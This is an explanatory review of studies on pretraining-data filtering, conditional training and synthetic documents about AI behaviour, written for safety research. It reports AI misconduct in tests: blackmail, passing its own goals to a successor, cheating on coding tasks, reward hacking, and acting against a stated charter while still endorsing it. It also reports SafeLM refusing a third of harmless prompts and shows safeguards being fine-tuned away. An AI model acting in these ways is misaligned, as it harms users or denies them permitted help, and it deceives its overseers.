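In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on areas of biology relevant to weapons. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a block list. The strong version deletes every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data. In the weak version, a classifier reviews the documents flagged in the final stage of training and keeps the harmless ones, which cuts the share deleted in that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

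O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with public multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous information. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on these questions, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to judge each answer separately, and showed no apparent loss on general tests outside biology.

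The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training, or about 300 million tokens, on text about the removed subjects. Post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms.

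Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in a prompt. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other. Filtering is a weaker safeguard when a model can search the web for the missing information. It can still be useful to a company that controls access to its model, because the company could supply the missing material only to users it trusts.

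Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, without a significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. They call this a reduction of 33 per cent, because guessing would score 25:

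$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

But the unfiltered model was less than 9 points above guessing, so it had little measurable knowledge to lose.

Distribution shift may also have affected the choice of filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they compared classifiers on synthetic ones. A large language model given written instructions performed best. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller fine-tuned classifier and filtered real pretraining data, accuracy on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

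Both studies tested models on the subjects that the filters targeted. O'Brien and colleagues even drew their block list from documents published alongside the test questions, so their result provides little evidence about how well filtering works for hazardous topics that a block list misses.

Filtering may work better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes single tokens instead of whole documents. It found that filtering out medical tokens reduced a 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical ability as much as cutting its training computation by a factor of 7,000, and that the effect grew with model size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. It is also unclear whether hazardous abilities can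 emerge from harmless text.

Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to remove without also removing useful knowledge. For example, defending a computer system takes much the same skills as attacking one. Anthropic raises this problem for both filtering and GRAM, an experimental alternative that it has not applied to any Claude model.

Companies publish little about their own filtering. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had removed harmful pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies could certainly do such filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

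### Labelling and rewriting

Removing harmful text from pretraining data seems to work less well for shaping conduct than for limiting knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that this is because a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. It may even need examples of abuse to learn what to avoid. This is a conjecture, but it gives developers a reason to keep harmful text and label it.

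Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of doing pretraining with human feedback. The best was conditional training, in which a reward model scores the text and the language model learns to predict each token given its score:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, c_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a token, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $c_i$ is the preference score. The model still learns from offensive text, but as an example of a low score. Developers can then ask it for text with a high score. Conditional training satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, and it matched ordinary pretraining on other tasks.

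This supports the hypothesis, but only for small models of around 100 million parameters. The tests also measured the same kinds of preference that the scores encode, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of situation. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which presents the same work, argues that text violating the preferences should stay in the training data. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained this way still acquires the harmful knowledge, which a user might extract.

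Maini and colleagues combined several interventions in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger or the history. For example, a web page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst material into moral lessons and into dialogues where an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also tagged unsafe passages, and during use the model avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag.

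Together these measures cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. The harmful requests in the test were new, but the training data included many refusals of such requests. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that SafeLM also refused 33.2 per cent of harmless prompts in their test. Different post-training of the same base model lowered this to 17.3 per cent but made attacks more successful.

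### Text about AI systems

The web contains many stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on such text makes a model behave the same way. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and behaving well in the other's.

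The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can pass on either its developers' goals or its own. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, but none for the 1,503 based on a textbook. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after identical post-training. The post-trained models had a system prompt stating that they were AI assistants.

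| Pretraining data | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Documents on misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Documents on aligned AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. When the system prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the misalignment rate on article questions was 9 per cent for models trained with the good examples and 34 per cent for those trained on ordinary data. Adding the good examples lowered average accuracy on seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, depending on when in training they appeared.

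The textbook results show that the effect extends to scenarios that had no documents of their own. But these questions have the same two-choice format as the others and cover similar risks, so the distribution shift is small. The model trained on ordinary data was also the most influenced by the order of the options, so part of its high rate may come from guessing, which alone would give a rate of 50 per cent.

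Good post-training can achieve similar rates without the synthetic documents. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of similar size, chose the misaligned action on 13.0 and 13.6 per cent of the article questions, close to the 12.4 per cent of the model with good examples. Unexpectedly, the model that had seen documents on misaligned AI throughout pretraining was better aligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary data. When Tice and colleagues added these documents only near the end of pretraining, the model stayed worse.

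Tice and colleagues also tried stories with virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these were much less effective than documents about the kinds of situation in the test. The stories may contain too little about AI behaviour, or models of this size may not be able to apply the stories' lessons to high-stakes choices. The documents about test-like situations made little difference to the models' broader personality traits.

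### Tests further from the documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and post-training, often on a smaller set of selected text. One copy of the model trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, a second trained on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

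The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, especially on the textbook questions. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the model that skipped the stage. One exception was a blackmail scenario, where the good examples helped more. In tests of agents, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

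This is evidence against the idea that a model simply copies the AIs it reads about. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model, however the AIs in them behave. Other kinds of document might still do better, since the study covers only one dataset and one stage of training.

Anthropic reports better results with documents that explain why a model should act in a certain way. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that act in line with it. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail or similar tests, so the shift from training to test was larger than with the textbook questions. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic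 now uses such documents to train Claude.

Anthropic also tested training a model on documents that explain its specification, then fine-tuning it on examples. This reduced agents' misconduct in unfamiliar tests more than fine-tuning alone did, at every amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

There are two possible reasons why documents might generalise better than conversations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests that question-and-answer pairs let a model learn patterns specific to that format, whereas plain documents force it to extract more general concepts. Kutasov and colleagues add that models are used to learning facts from documents. In their tests, models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations, but the advantage was less clear on open-ended questions about values.

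Their other experiments suggest that the content of the data may matter more than the stage of training. They fine-tuned a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises users on ethical dilemmas. This reduced misconduct in the agent tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble those tests did, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Post-training can therefore generalise too, if the examples teach ethical reasoning.

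### Early or late

Minder and colleagues made the most direct comparison of timing. They added short first-person reflections to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the text in light of a constitution. Some models were trained on these reflections from the start, some only in midtraining, and some never. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

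The models were then tested on moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers that a life-saving drug trial used fabricated results and must decide whether to report it. At the larger scale, the models trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option about 18 points less often than the ordinary model, and adding the same reflections only in midtraining did not help. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this advantage was only about 2 points.

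This seems to conflict with the results of Tice and colleagues, who found that adding documents near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. After post-training, with no system prompt, the misalignment rate on article questions was 13.2 per cent when documents were added throughout pretraining and 15.2 per cent when they were added in a final 1-billion-token stage, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. But the documents in both cases described the same situations as the questions. Late training may be enough to teach specific responses, while general values may take longer to learn. This explanation fits Minder and colleagues' finding that adding the reflections in midtraining worked at least as well against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, as adding them from the start.

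The early advantage on dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training conversations used the same voice and values as the reflections, so developers who curate pretraining data this way can't treat post-training as a separate problem.

### When later training pulls the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when post-training contradicts the earlier documents. The models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimise costs. All of them then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

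In new cases where the motives conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, favoured the cheaper crew, the rate fell to 13 per cent. The model trained on cost-cutting documents also changed easily, with its rate of choosing the cheaper crew falling from 92 to 46 per cent. In conversation, the charter-trained model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change in its behaviour.

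The test cases differed from the fine-tuning examples in a controlled way, by separating two motives that had always led to the same choice. Baines and colleagues also ran an experiment in which every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, and tested whether models followed charter rules that appeared only in the documents. The large model followed these rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone applying them.

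Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. These results show that a model can learn a principle without acting on it, though they come mostly from single training runs in a simple setting, and companies may have better methods.

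Training on unrelated material does less damage to values. The models of Tice and colleagues kept roughly the same misalignment rates through a further 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. When Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them became less aligned, but those that had seen the reflections from the start stayed more aligned than the rest. Refusals were more fragile, with the success rate of direct harmful requests rising from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, whichever pretraining data the model had seen. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent.

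Curated documents have so far failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Tice and colleagues report a negative result, as does *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which tested a more targeted approach on a 70-billion-parameter model. It used about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating to score well on a task, as compatible with good values. The documents did not stop the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it later learned to cheat.
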